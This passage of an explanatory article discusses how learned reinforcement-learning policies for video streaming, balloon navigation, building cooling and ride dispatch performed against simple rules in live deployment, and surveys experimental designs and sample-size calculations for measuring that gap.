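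Most of the original Pensieve study used a single video for both training and testing. Puffer has six channels of live television, and the size of a chunk at a given quality setting varies from moment to moment. The Puffer researchers therefore had to use Pensieve's multi-video version, which its designers had tested less.

**Bitrate and picture quality.** Pensieve's reward counts bitrate, but the trial measured picture quality using SSIM, and a higher bitrate doesn't always improve picture quality. Unlike Pensieve, BBA and the planning algorithms also received the SSIM of every version of the upcoming chunks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might do better with this information.

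The difference in objectives is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, and bitrate is the quality measure in Pensieve's reward. Pensieve may still have scored higher on the full reward, which also penalizes stalls and jumps in bitrate.

### Retraining on Puffer's recordings

Yan and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by training a new version of Pensieve on speeds recorded in randomly chosen Puffer sessions. In January 2020 they compared it with the original Pensieve, BBA and Fugu in a randomized trial of 244,028 streams. The new version did better than the original but significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu.

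Retraining Pensieve on Puffer's own speeds helped but didn't close the gap with BBA. The wrong mix of speeds in its original training recordings could therefore be part of the problem, but is unlikely to be all of it.

The experiment doesn't show which of the other causes mattered. The retrained policy still learned from replayed speeds, without real delays or competing traffic, and it kept Pensieve's bitrate-based reward. A single retrained network also can't show how much the result depended on the details of training.

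Simulators can produce good streaming policies. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes two later policies, Maguro and Unagi, that researchers also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using Puffer's recordings. They became the best performers on Puffer, well ahead of BBA. Replayed speeds were evidently good enough for training them, so some of Pensieve's trouble was probably specific to Pensieve or to how people trained it.

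### Fugu in the emulator and in live service

Fugu allows a cleaner test of the training environment's effect, because the researchers could train the same predictor on different data without changing the planning method. The normal Fugu learned from Puffer's live streams. For each chunk sent, the training data contained its size, the state of the connection and the time it took to arrive. The predictor, a neural network, learned to estimate the probability of each possible arrival time.

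Yan and colleagues trained a second version of Fugu entirely in their emulator and ran both versions on the live site in early 2019. Across 44,326 streams, the emulator-trained version did far worse than the normal Fugu and worse than every other algorithm. The two versions differed only in their training, so the emulator's data must have caused the failure, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the data was responsible.

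Fugu led BBA on stalls, picture quality and smoothness only when all its parts were in place, so live data alone wasn't enough. A variant with a simple linear predictor, trained in the same way, stalled 2.5 times as much as the normal version. Another variant, which predicted a single arrival time instead of probabilities for a range of times, stalled five times as much.

The researchers retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of streams, so the policy changed during the main trial. To test whether retraining was necessary, they froze versions from February, March, April and May 2019 and compared them with the daily-retrained version over 490,596 streams in the second half of the year. The frozen versions did about as well, even though some were up to 11 months old by the end.

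A fixed learned policy can therefore hold its performance for most of a year if it was trained on suitable data. Yan and colleagues suggest that Puffer's audience may not have changed much, or that the predictor's training data was already varied enough. They warn that an unfamiliar network could still cause sudden trouble.

### A small lead at Facebook

Two years after Pensieve, its lead designer and colleagues at Facebook tested a similar policy on a much larger service (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*). They trained a neural network in a simulator with more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook video sessions. In simulation, a few of the reward settings they tried produced policies that beat Facebook's existing hand-designed method on both quality and stalls.

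They didn't deploy the network itself. Its decisions turned out to follow a nearly straight-line pattern, so they fitted a formula that engineers could read and check:

target chunk size = a × predicted connection speed + b × buffer level + c

The player then chose the highest bitrate within the target. In simulation, this simplification worsened average stalls by 0.8 per cent and quality by 0.6 per cent. The deployed policy was about as simple as a hand-written rule, though its three numbers came from training. A linear policy that the researchers trained directly did worse than the existing method.

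In a week-long live test with over 30 million sessions, the formula delivered a 1.6 per cent higher average bitrate than the existing method and 0.4 per cent fewer stalls. The bitrate was clearly higher every day, but Yan and colleagues consider the improvement in stalls to be within the range of statistical noise.

The learned policy therefore still achieved a higher bitrate, but the gain was small compared with those in academic papers. Mao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test's viewers, who used web browsers on mostly well-connected computers. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the learned policy raised bitrate by 5.9 per cent and reduced stalls by 2.4 per cent. Xia and colleagues' tests also used a fast internet path, which left a learned policy little room to improve.

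The rule in Facebook's test may also have been stronger than BBA, since Facebook's engineers had tuned it carefully and it used the same information as the learned policy. It is hard to compare a small lead over that rule with the lack of a lead over a simple rule in another service. Neither result predicts how a learned policy would perform against a different rule or with a different audience.

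### Policies that led on Puffer and fell behind elsewhere

Puffer is limited to one server, at Stanford, and to viewers in the United States. Yan and colleagues said in 2020 that they didn't know whether their results would hold for a server elsewhere.

Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer's audience has become less representative because viewers with good connections kept coming back while those with poor ones gave up, a form of survivorship bias. Fugu's streams spent about 50 per cent less of their time stalled in February 2025 than in February 2019, although Fugu had not been retrained. Faster home internet could also have reduced stalling. In either case, the fixed policy performed better because the connections it served had changed.

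To test algorithms on a wider range of connections, the researchers built ABR-Arena, a platform with servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. They paid people to watch videos through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Because they were paid, these viewers had less reason to leave when the picture froze. Between February and June 2025, 11,156 people from 93 countries watched 510 hours of video. Like Puffer, ABR-Arena assigned each session to an algorithm at random.

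On Puffer in March 2025, Maguro and Unagi performed better than Fugu, and BBA performed worst. On ABR-Arena, Maguro and Unagi stalled more than three and a half times as much as Fugu, while BBA stalled about as much as Fugu. In São Paulo, Maguro and Unagi spent more than 3 per cent of the time stalled. They had stalled less than BBA on Puffer but stalled more than it on ABR-Arena. BBA still had lower picture quality, but Hoffman and colleagues judge that it made the better trade-off between quality and stalls in the difficult locations.

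This matches the comparison of a reference gap with a live gap more closely than the original Pensieve tests and the Puffer trial do, because the same researchers compared the same policies and the same rule on two live platforms, using the same two measures. The results also fit the idea that rules are steadier, since BBA's stalls varied less between locations than those of Maguro and Unagi. However, Fugu also did well. Its stalls were 86 per cent higher in São Paulo than in Ohio, but it avoided the collapse of the other two learned policies. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to its combination of a learned predictor with a conventional planner.

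The data are preliminary and include only 20 hours of video from Mumbai and 302 from Zurich. The average viewer watched for less than three minutes, so the start of a stream, when the buffer is still filling, counted for more than it would in a long session, which could hurt one policy more than another. The servers ran mostly on a commercial cloud, and a large streaming company's own network might give different results.

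### Balloons that stay in place

Learned policies have also continued to outperform simple rules in deployments outside video streaming. But companies probably publish more of their successes than their failures, so individual cases don't show how often learned policies do this.

Loon, a project of Alphabet's research company X, flew balloons that provided internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines, so a controller kept each one near one place by moving it up or down into winds that blew in a useful direction. The controller relied on sparse wind measurements and imperfect forecasts.

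Loon's engineers trained a controller by reinforcement learning and had good results in simulation, but they worried that the real stratosphere would be too different. According to X's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they first tested it over Peru in July 2019. One balloon used the learned controller, while another nearby used StationSeeker, the older navigation algorithm. The second balloon provided a baseline, as a simple rule does in deployment, because both flew in the same region at the same time. They would not have met exactly the same winds, however, and one pair of flights is too few to tell whether a difference in performance came from the controllers or from luck.

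*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence. It reports a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean in which the learned controller outperformed Loon's previous algorithm, StationSeeker. It also reports that the controller coped with the natural variety of stratospheric winds. One likely reason is that the team had added artificial variation to the training data (data augmentation) to make up for imperfect wind records. Broader training also helped the tutoring program and the CoinRun agent. But StationSeeker was a working navigation system that engineers had built for this task, so it was a more elaborate baseline than BBA or "send the nearest free driver".

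### Cooling two commercial buildings

The other field test involved large cooling systems, which use chillers, pumps and cooling towers to remove heat from buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learned policy chose settings such as water temperatures and decided which equipment to run. The baseline was the hand-written instructions that normally control such a system. Engineers had tuned them before the experiment, which made them harder to beat.

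The learned policy used 9 per cent less energy than the rule at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept occupants about as comfortable. Each experiment lasted three months. Because two policies can't run one cooling system at the same time, the researchers mainly alternated them from day to day. They also compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

These results show the live gap but not how it differs from a reference gap, which the researchers couldn't measure before deployment because they had no accurate simulator of either system. They also retrained the policy every day on the latest data, so its performance could change even if the building did not. The energy savings grew during the experiment, and Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement.

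How long the lead would last is also uncertain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. The buildings kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up, then recover when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them, and then their readings jump. During the experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the policy's decisions to the equipment.

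The savings depended strongly on the weather. They were larger on cool days with little demand for cooling. On hot days, the equipment ran close to full capacity, which left the learned policy few choices and reduced its lead over the rule. A building manager who measured the gap in October and again in July could find it smaller in July even if the equipment and both policies had not changed.

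## How can both policies be measured under the same conditions?

If a manager measures one cooling policy in October and the other in July, the difference in weather affects the comparison. Running the learned policy and the rule side by side would help, but only one of them can handle a given case, such as one viewer's session or one evening in a city, so nobody observes the return the other would have produced. Engineers can estimate that missing return in five main ways, each of which gives the wrong gap between the policies if its assumption fails.

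### Giving the rule a small random share of cases

A streaming company could randomly assign 5 per cent of its sessions to the rule and the rest to the learned policy. The software would pick the policy when a session starts and keep it until the viewer leaves. The live gap is the average return of the learned policy's sessions minus that of the rule's. Yan and colleagues assigned Puffer's sessions at random in this way.

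Random assignment is valuable mainly because it balances conditions that nobody records. For example, the company may not know how many devices share each viewer's connection, but with enough sessions, crowded connections will make up almost the same fraction of both groups.

That balance disappears if engineers choose which policy handles each connection, for example by sending difficult connections to the rule because they trust it more there. Suppose half of all connections are slow. The learned policy earns 90 on fast connections and 50 on slow ones, while the rule earns 85 and 45, so the true gap is 5 on both. If 80 per cent of the rule's sessions are slow, the rule averages 53, while the learned policy, which still gets a nearly even mix, averages about 71. The measured gap is then about 18. If someone later redefines a difficult connection, the measured gap will change even if the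 network stays the same.

Comparing the two policies separately on slow and fast sessions would recover the true gap of 5 here. This works only if the company has recorded whatever made the cases difficult, and often it hasn't.

Assignment can also become biased by accident. Many systems fall back on a simple rule when the neural network takes too long to respond, which probably happens more often on busy evenings. If the company counts those sessions as the rule's, the rule's results will include extra sessions from bad evenings. The company should count every session under the policy it was randomly assigned.

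Even when policies are assigned perfectly at random, the comparison assumes that a session's return doesn't depend on the policies other sessions get. This is reasonable for two viewers on separate connections in different towns, but it is often false when cases compete for something.

### When the policies share roads, links or stock

The policy used in one case can affect the reward in another, a problem statisticians call *interference*. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with ten applications that shared one network link. Some used one connection and the others used two. In every mixture tested, the applications with two connections got twice the throughput (data delivered per second) of those with one. But when all ten used two connections, each got the same throughput as when all ten used one. The link's capacity hadn't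 changed, so the advantage in the mixtures came entirely from the other applications' share. Switching all ten from one connection to two also tripled the percentage of data that had to be sent again.

They repeated the test with BBR and Cubic, the two congestion-control methods from the earlier comparisons. Whichever method ran on just one of the ten connections looked much faster than the other, but the two were equally fast when each ran on all ten. A small trial of either method would therefore have favoured the one being tried.

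To see what goes wrong, let L(p) be the learned policy's average return when it handles a fraction p of all cases, and let S(p) be the rule's average return in that same mixture. A trial with random assignment measures

L(p) − S(p)

whereas the gap between full use of one policy and full use of the other is

L(1) − S(0)

These are equal if there is no interference. Otherwise they can have opposite signs, as Spang and colleagues found in an experiment with Netflix. Netflix had limited the bitrate of its videos during the pandemic to reduce the load on the internet, and the researchers wanted to measure the effect. They used two similar links to one internet provider, both congested every evening. For five days, they limited 95 per cent of sessions on one link and 5 per cent on the other, about 14 million sessions in all.

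Within each link, the limited sessions had about 5 per cent lower throughput than the unlimited ones. But limiting most of the videos on the first link had freed capacity for every session there. Compared with the unlimited sessions on the second link, throughput on the first was 12 per cent higher for the limited sessions and 16 per cent higher for the few unlimited ones. Comparing sessions only within a link therefore missed the improvement.

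Before the experiment, one link already had about 20 per cent more sessions with stalls than the other, though throughput did not differ significantly. The experiment also tested a bitrate limit rather than a learned policy, but any two policies that send different amounts of data over one link could interfere in the same way.

Two dispatch policies interfere with each other because they use the same drivers and roads. Azagirre and colleagues decided against splitting Lyft's users between policies for this reason. A learned dispatcher that spreads drivers more evenly across the city also shortens the wait for riders whose requests go to the simpler method, so a split would understate the learned dispatcher's benefit. In a warehouse, an ordering policy that promises the last items early leaves less stock for the other policy's customers.

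If the company measured the reference gap by running each policy alone in the simulator, but measured the live gap by splitting the city's riders between the policies, the two gaps could differ even without distribution shift. Using the same split in the simulator would reduce this problem if the simulator models competition for drivers realistically.

### Alternating the policies by time block

Another solution is a *switchback* experiment, which runs one policy across the whole city for a while, then the other. Luo and colleagues used a version of this when they alternated the cooling policies from day to day.

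Azagirre and colleagues illustrate Lyft's procedure with one-hour blocks. For each pair of hours in the first week, a random draw decides which policy runs in the first hour, and the other policy runs in the second. The next week reverses the schedule, so if the learned policy ran from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday in week one, the older method runs at that time in week two. Each region gets its own draws. Over the two weeks, each policy runs once in every hour of the week, which balances the regular pattern of demand.

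The design requires each block's reward to depend only on the policy running in that block. This is never quite true in a city, because drivers start each block wherever the previous block's policy left them. The effect of one block's policy on the next block's reward is called *carry-over*.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, explain why alternating between a nearest-driver rule and a dispatcher that plans ahead makes the measured gap between them too small, perhaps far too small. The planner leaves drivers in good places, so the rule starts its block with drivers unusually well placed. The rule leaves them in worse places, and the planner has to start its block from there.

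The usual remedy is a *burn-in period*, an interval after each switch whose data the company throws away. In Hu and Wager's model, the influence of the old policy shrinks at least as fast as

e^(−t/m)

where t is the time since the switch and m, the *mixing time*, measures how slowly the city forgets. If m is one hour, at most 37 per cent of the influence remains after one hour and 5 per cent after three.

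At Lyft, most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle after the learned policy took over. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that blocks had to last more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company. Longer blocks meant fewer of them each week, so every test of a new version took longer. They also discarded data from just before each switch, since a trip that starts under one policy can end under the other. (Lyft's learned policy kept updating itself throughout, so its experiment didn't compare two fixed policies.)

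Discarding data can introduce its own bias. If a company always switches at 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. and discards the first two hours after each switch, its results will never include the start of the rush hour, when the gap between the policies may be largest. Hu and Wager show that if the gap varies a lot between the discarded hours and the rest, long blocks with no burn-in can be the better choice for a simple comparison of averages. But halving the worst-case error then takes about eight times as much data, compared with roughly four times when a burn-in works well.

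They also propose a correction. If the company chooses each block's policy by a fresh coin toss, the same policy continues about half the time. The opening hours of those blocks do not closely follow a switch, so the company can keep them and count them twice, to replace the opening hours it discarded from blocks that began with a switch.

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) derives the best schedule when carry-over ends after a known time, and gives a way to estimate that time from data. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) extends the problem to several places that affect one another, such as neighbouring cities that share drivers. Without carry-over, the schedule it finds to be best in the worst case makes a new random draw every period. If effects last for p periods, the schedule in the simpler cases keeps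 the first draw for 2p periods and then makes a new one every p periods. For places that don't affect one another, *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes a design that randomizes each one separately.

No schedule helps much if a policy's effects last very long. A rider who waits twenty minutes under the rule may delete the app, and the learned policy then loses that rider's fares for months. Hu and Wager's model excludes effects that persist or build up like this. The design can also fail if another event, such as a weekly street market, repeatedly falls in the same policy's blocks.

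### Replaying recorded inputs in a simulator

A company can record the inputs to its service and run both policies on them in a simulator, which avoids using the rule on live customers. For video streaming, the recording usually contains the connection's speed during each download. Running both policies on the same recorded speeds removes much of the random variation between sessions from the comparison.

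Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, call the necessary assumption an *exogenous trace*: the recording would have been the same whichever policy had been running. A typical simulator for streaming then updates the buffer after each chunk as follows:

new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size ÷ recorded speed) + chunk length

However, the speed depends partly on chunk size, as it does in the recordings used to train Pensieve. Congestion control starts a transfer at a low rate, so a small chunk may finish before the connection reaches full speed.

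Suppose the learned policy sent a 0.5-megabyte chunk in one second, and the rule would have sent a 2-megabyte chunk. The simulator divides 2 megabytes by the recorded speed of 0.5 megabytes per second and predicts a four-second download, which causes a one-second stall if the buffer holds three seconds of video. In reality, the larger download might have sped up and finished in two seconds, with no stall. In that case, replay would wrongly predict a stall for the rule because it used a recorded speed that was low partly because the learned policy sent small chunks.

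Alomar and colleagues found this bias in more than ten months of Puffer data, covering over 230,000 sessions. They compared sessions using BBA with those using BOLA2, a version of another hand-written algorithm. Puffer had assigned the sessions at random, so the connections should have been equally good, but the recorded speeds clearly differed. When the researchers replayed BOLA2's recordings with BBA making the choices, the predicted buffer levels were closer to those of real BOLA2 users than to those of real BBA users.

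The connection's underlying capacity is a *latent confounder*, a hidden condition that affects both what the algorithm does and how well it performs. CausalSim estimates this capacity from the recordings and then predicts the speed that a different chunk would have achieved. It needs recordings from a randomized trial of several algorithms. Random assignment gives every algorithm the same distribution of hidden capacities, so if the distribution of estimated capacities differs between algorithms, the model has not yet separated the effect of the connection from the effect of the algorithm's choices.

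The CausalSim paper reports a live test on Puffer of a related algorithm, BOLA1, that had been tuned using CausalSim. Ordinary replay had wrongly predicted that the tuned version would stall more than BBA, at 1.34 times the rate, when in live service it stalled less, at 0.7 times the rate. Across the wider evaluation, CausalSim's stalling predictions were off by up to 28 per cent, compared with 49 to 68 per cent for an expert-designed replay simulator.

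A simulator should reproduce the learned policy's live return when it replays that policy's own recordings. This check is necessary but weak, since the simulator can pass it and still be wrong about the rule's return. The recorded speeds resulted from the learned policy's choices and may not be right for the rule's.

Replay can also miss the shift the company is looking for. If a bridge has closed but remains open in the simulator, both policies will route vehicles across it, even if the recorded requests are recent. CausalSim has a similar limitation. Alomar and colleagues recommend collecting new randomized data and retraining the model when conditions change significantly, so a company can't rely on an old version of the model to detect such a change.

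### Estimating the rule's return from logs

The learned policy's logs come from the live environment, so they reflect a closed bridge even if no simulator does. *Off-policy evaluation* uses one policy's logs to estimate the reward another policy would have received. The simplest case is a service that makes one decision per visit, such as which podcast to recommend on its home page. For each visit, the logs contain an observation o (the service's data about the visitor), an action a, a reward r and the learned policy's probability of choosing that action.

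The standard method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to actions that the rule would take more often than the learned policy does:

estimated return of the rule = (1/n) Σ [rule(aᵢ|oᵢ) ÷ learned(aᵢ|oᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged visits, and rule(a|o) and learned(a|o) are the probabilities that each policy picks action a after observation o. The formula works because the learned policy's probabilities cancel on average. For one observation, with r(a,o) as the average reward for each action,

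Σ learned(a|o) × [rule(a|o) ÷ learned(a|o)] × r(a,o) = Σ rule(a|o) × r(a,o)

The right-hand side is the rule's expected reward. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) lists what this requires: the company must know the probabilities, the choice must be random given the observation, and one visitor's reward must not depend on what others were shown. This simple method therefore doesn't work for dispatch, where there is interference because each assignment changes which drivers remain for the next rider.

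Suppose the rule always recommends the most popular podcast. If the learned policy recommends that podcast in half of visits, each of those visits gets a weight of 2 and all others get a weight of 0, which is workable. If the learned policy recommends it in 1 of every 100 visits, the weight is 100, and the estimate depends entirely on about 10 visits out of 1,000. With a reward of 1 for a click, one extra click among those 10 visits raises the estimated click rate by ten percentage points.

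If the learned policy never recommends that podcast, every weight is 0, so the estimate is 0 whatever the true click rate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate leaves out exactly the reward that the rule would earn on average from actions the learned policy never takes. More data from the learned policy can't correct this.

When rewards are penalties, the error makes the rule look better than it is, because a missing penalty counts as zero. In Sachdeva and colleagues' example, rewards run from −1 to 0. A policy with a true average of −0.7 can look as good as one with −0.1 if 60 per cent of its choices never appear in the logs.

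Many learned policies are deterministic because they always choose the action with the highest score. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of missing actions. Logs from such a policy provide evidence about the rule only where the two policies agree, and those may be the easy cases.

Two checks can help identify unreliable estimates. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² ÷ Σw² for weights w, estimates how many unweighted observations would be as informative as the weighted data. In the example with ten visits of weight 100, it is 10. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses this measure to rank estimates by risk before anyone relies on them. The average weight should also be close to 1. If two deterministic policies agree on 300 visits out of 1,000, the effective sample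 size is a respectable 300, but the average weight is only 0.3 because 70 per cent of the rule's choices are missing from the data.

Engineers often cap or discard very large weights to reduce the estimate's variance. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this typically changes the population the estimate describes. The company may then get a precise estimate for visitors for whom the two policies behave alike.

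Long episodes make these problems much worse, because the weight for a whole episode is the product of the ratios at every step. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the learned policy picks the rule's action with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, it matches the rule throughout only about once in 38,000 episodes. A common alternative is to weight each step's reward by the ratios up to that step, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that this doesn't always reduce the variance.

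Medical records present the same difficulty. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) considers policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unless a deterministic treatment policy closely resembles what doctors already do, all but a tiny fraction of patients' histories get zero weight.

A company that plans ahead can collect better logs. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the policy to be evaluated chose among the 10 best of 10,000 items. When the logged choices were spread over 10 items that merely looked promising, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations of uniformly random choices. For monitoring, the learned policy could take the rule's action with a probability of at least 5 per cent on every visit, which would keep every weight at 20 or below. But this would amount to randomly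 assigning single decisions, and because some visitors would get the rule's recommendation, the method would no longer be free of live risk.

### Comparing with the rule's historical average

If the rule ran the service before the learned policy replaced it, the easiest design is to use its average return from that period, which the company may already have, as an estimate of its return today. This assumes that the rule's return hasn't changed. That assumption is a poor fit for this test, because the environmental shift the test is meant to detect could also change the rule's return.

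In the earlier example where many offices close, the learned policy earns 70 and the rule would earn 52. Against the rule's historical 80, the learned policy appears to be behind by 10, although it is really ahead by 18. Subtracting a fixed number also adds nothing to the measurement of change:

(70 − 80) − (100 − 80) = 70 − 100 = −30

The rule's average cancels, leaving only the fall in the learned policy's own return.

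A forecast is somewhat better than a fixed average because it can follow a trend. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of three imaginary agents that all average 10, but one holds steady and the other two decline at different speeds. They acknowledge, however, that forecasting is only an observational study if the timing of a shift can't be controlled. Forecasting the rule's return also requires fairly recent data from the rule, which a company won't have if it retired the rule two years ago.

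Spang and colleagues tested before-and-after comparisons on their Netflix data. In a week when they had changed nothing, most measures showed a false effect, probably because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. A design that alternated days produced no false effects in that week. When they reconstructed both designs from the bitrate experiment, the alternating version came close to the full comparison of the two links, while the before-and-after version was biased for throughput and two other measures. They still recommend before-and-after comparisons as a quick check, because the data already exist.

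### Choosing a design

For independent video sessions, a small random share is usually the best choice. For a dispatch service, where the policies compete for drivers, a switchback is better if the company can accept using the rule across the whole city for several hours at a time. The other three designs don't require live use of the rule, so a company could run them continuously and start a live comparison when the results look suspicious.

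| Design | Cost | Risk to customers | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random share | Moderate: both policies must run live | Low: few cases get the rule | Interference; non-random routing |
| Switchback | High: long blocks and discarded data | Higher: everyone gets the rule during its blocks | Carry-over; events that coincide with one policy's blocks |
| Replay | Moderate to high: needs recordings and a realistic simulator | None | Inputs that the old policy influenced; outdated simulator |
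| Importance weighting | Low if the logs include action probabilities | None, unless the company adds random actions | Actions missing from the logs; interference |
| Historical average | Very low | None | Any change in the rule's own return since it last ran |

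## How much data does the comparison need before it can warn?

A 10-point change in the gap between the policies is hard to detect if returns typically vary by 40 points from one evening to the next. In the dispatch example, a company with that much variation would need about 251 evenings of each policy for a good chance of detecting the change. Comparing the policies under matched conditions can reduce this to about 51, while rare large losses and daily checks increase the number needed.

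### The variance of the measured gap

Let σ_L and σ_S be the standard deviations of the learned policy's and the rule's returns. If the company adds up n independent returns from one policy, their variances add up to nσ². Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², so the average return has variance σ²/n. If the two policies run in separate episodes, the variances of their averages add too:

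variance of the measured gap = σ_L²/n_L + σ_S²/n_S

The uncertainties in the two averages add even though the company subtracts one average from the other, because bad luck for the rule distorts the gap just as much as good luck for the learned policy does.

Now suppose each of the learned policy's episodes has a partner in which the rule faced nearly the same conditions, for example because a simulator replayed the same requests. A rainy evening then lowers both returns, and some of the noise cancels. With n pairs and a correlation of ρ between the two returns in a pair,

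variance of the measured gap = (σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S)/n

If both policies have the same standard deviation σ, the variance simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Compared with using separate episodes, a correlation of 0.8 therefore reduces the variance by four-fifths, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

### From variance to a number of episodes

Suppose both standard deviations are 40 and the company knows the reference gap exactly. It wants a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a *power* of 80 per cent, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 10 in the gap. The test is two-sided, so it raises an alarm whether the gap shrinks or grows.

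Such a test reports a change when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from the reference gap, where the standard error is the square root of the variance above. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, a true change must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that cutoff, or 2.80 standard errors in total. For a true change of 10, the standard error can therefore be at most 10 ÷ 2.80 = 3.57. Setting 2 × 40²/n equal to 3.57² gives n ≈ 251.

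| Arrangement | Learned-policy episodes | Rule episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, unpaired | 251 | 251 |
| Pairs with a correlation of 0.8 | 51 | 51 |
| Rule gets a tenth of traffic | 1,260 | 140 |
| Rule gets a twentieth of traffic | 2,510 | 132 |

When the rule gets a small share of episodes, the learned policy's average becomes very precise, and nearly all the noise in the comparison comes from the rule. The company needs at least about 126 episodes of the rule, however much data it collects from the learned policy. With a smaller share, fewer customers get the rule, but the company waits longer for the result.

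A streaming service with thousands of sessions a day can easily collect this much data. But a dispatch company that operates in one city and alternates policies from evening to evening would need 502 evenings, or more than 16 months, and conditions there might change several times in that period.

The required number of evenings is also inversely proportional to the square of the change. In the earlier example, detecting the gap change of −30, when drivers log off without warning, would take about 28 evenings of each policy. Detecting the change of −2, when many offices close, would take about 6,300.

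### Error in the reference gap

The company has to estimate the reference gap as well, and that estimate has its own variance. If it comes from m unpaired episodes of each policy in the training environment,

variance of the measured gap change = 2σ²/n + 2σ²/m

With 1,000 reference episodes of each policy, the company needs about 335 live episodes of each instead of 251. With only 251 reference episodes of each, no amount of live data will give 80 per cent power, because the variance in the estimated reference gap is already as large as the total variance the test allows.

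Reference episodes are usually easy to generate if the training environment is a simulator, which can also run both policies on the same requests. With a thousand such pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the comparison would again need only about 265 live episodes.

An error in the reference gap also doesn't average out over time. If the company estimates the gap at 23 points when it is really 20, every later measurement will seem to show a loss of 3 points, and with enough live data a test will flag that loss as a change.

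### Rare, large losses

These calculations assume that the average of a few hundred returns is roughly normally distributed and that the company knows the standard deviation. Both assumptions are doubtful for *heavy-tailed* returns, where a few extreme episodes account for much of the variation.

Suppose that, under either policy, the company loses an extra 1,000 points on one evening in 1,000. The standard deviation rises from 40 to about 51, and the unpaired test needs about 408 evenings of each policy instead of 251. But 78 per cent of samples of 251 evenings contain no such loss. A company that estimated the standard deviation from one of those samples would get about 40 and plan too small a test.

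Stalls on Puffer are similarly uneven. Only 4 per cent of the streams in the main trial stalled, and connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14 per cent of viewing time but 83 per cent of stalls. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about 2 stream-years of data (two years of video across all streams) to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15 per cent.

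That looks optimistic for stalls, because the trial's confidence intervals for time stalled were wide even with at least 2.5 stream-years per algorithm. If a typical interval is 17 per cent either side of the average, detecting a 15 per cent difference would take roughly 13 stream-years per algorithm, by the same power calculation as above.

Puffer collected about 60 stream-days of video a day across all its algorithms, so it took about 12 days to collect 2 stream-years. A simple rule given 5 per cent of that traffic would have needed eight months to collect as much. YouTube would take about a second if, as Yan and colleagues understand, it has more than 60 million streams playing at any time. A sample from one second wouldn't represent the rest of the day, and they expect systematic errors to matter more than chance for services of that size.

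A company can reduce the noise by capping extreme returns, provided it applies the same cap before and after deployment. But it then can't tell if losses beyond the cap get worse, and those may be the losses it cares about most.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An ordinary test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate if the company fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Someone watching a dashboard looks every day. If each of k independent tests has a false alarm rate of α, the probability of at least one false alarm is

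1 − (1 − α)^k

If a company runs 30 independent daily tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent. Usually a company adds each day's data to what it already has and tests the total again, so consecutive tests share most of their data and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. It still reaches about 19 per cent after ten evenly spaced tests, and keeps rising with further tests. This happens because the measured gap between the policy and the rule fluctuates as data arrive, and a company that stops the first time the gap crosses the cutoff treats a temporary fluctuation as a shift.

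In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, as results came in from simulated comparisons of robot policies. The test's false alarm rate rose above the intended 5 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of looks. With 30 looks, each test is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.17 per cent. In the dispatch example, this roughly doubles the data needed for 80 per cent power at any one look, from 251 to 508 episodes of each policy. The correction is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. It also requires the company to decide in advance how many times it will look, which it can't do if the monitor runs indefinitely.

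### A running sum of small shortfalls

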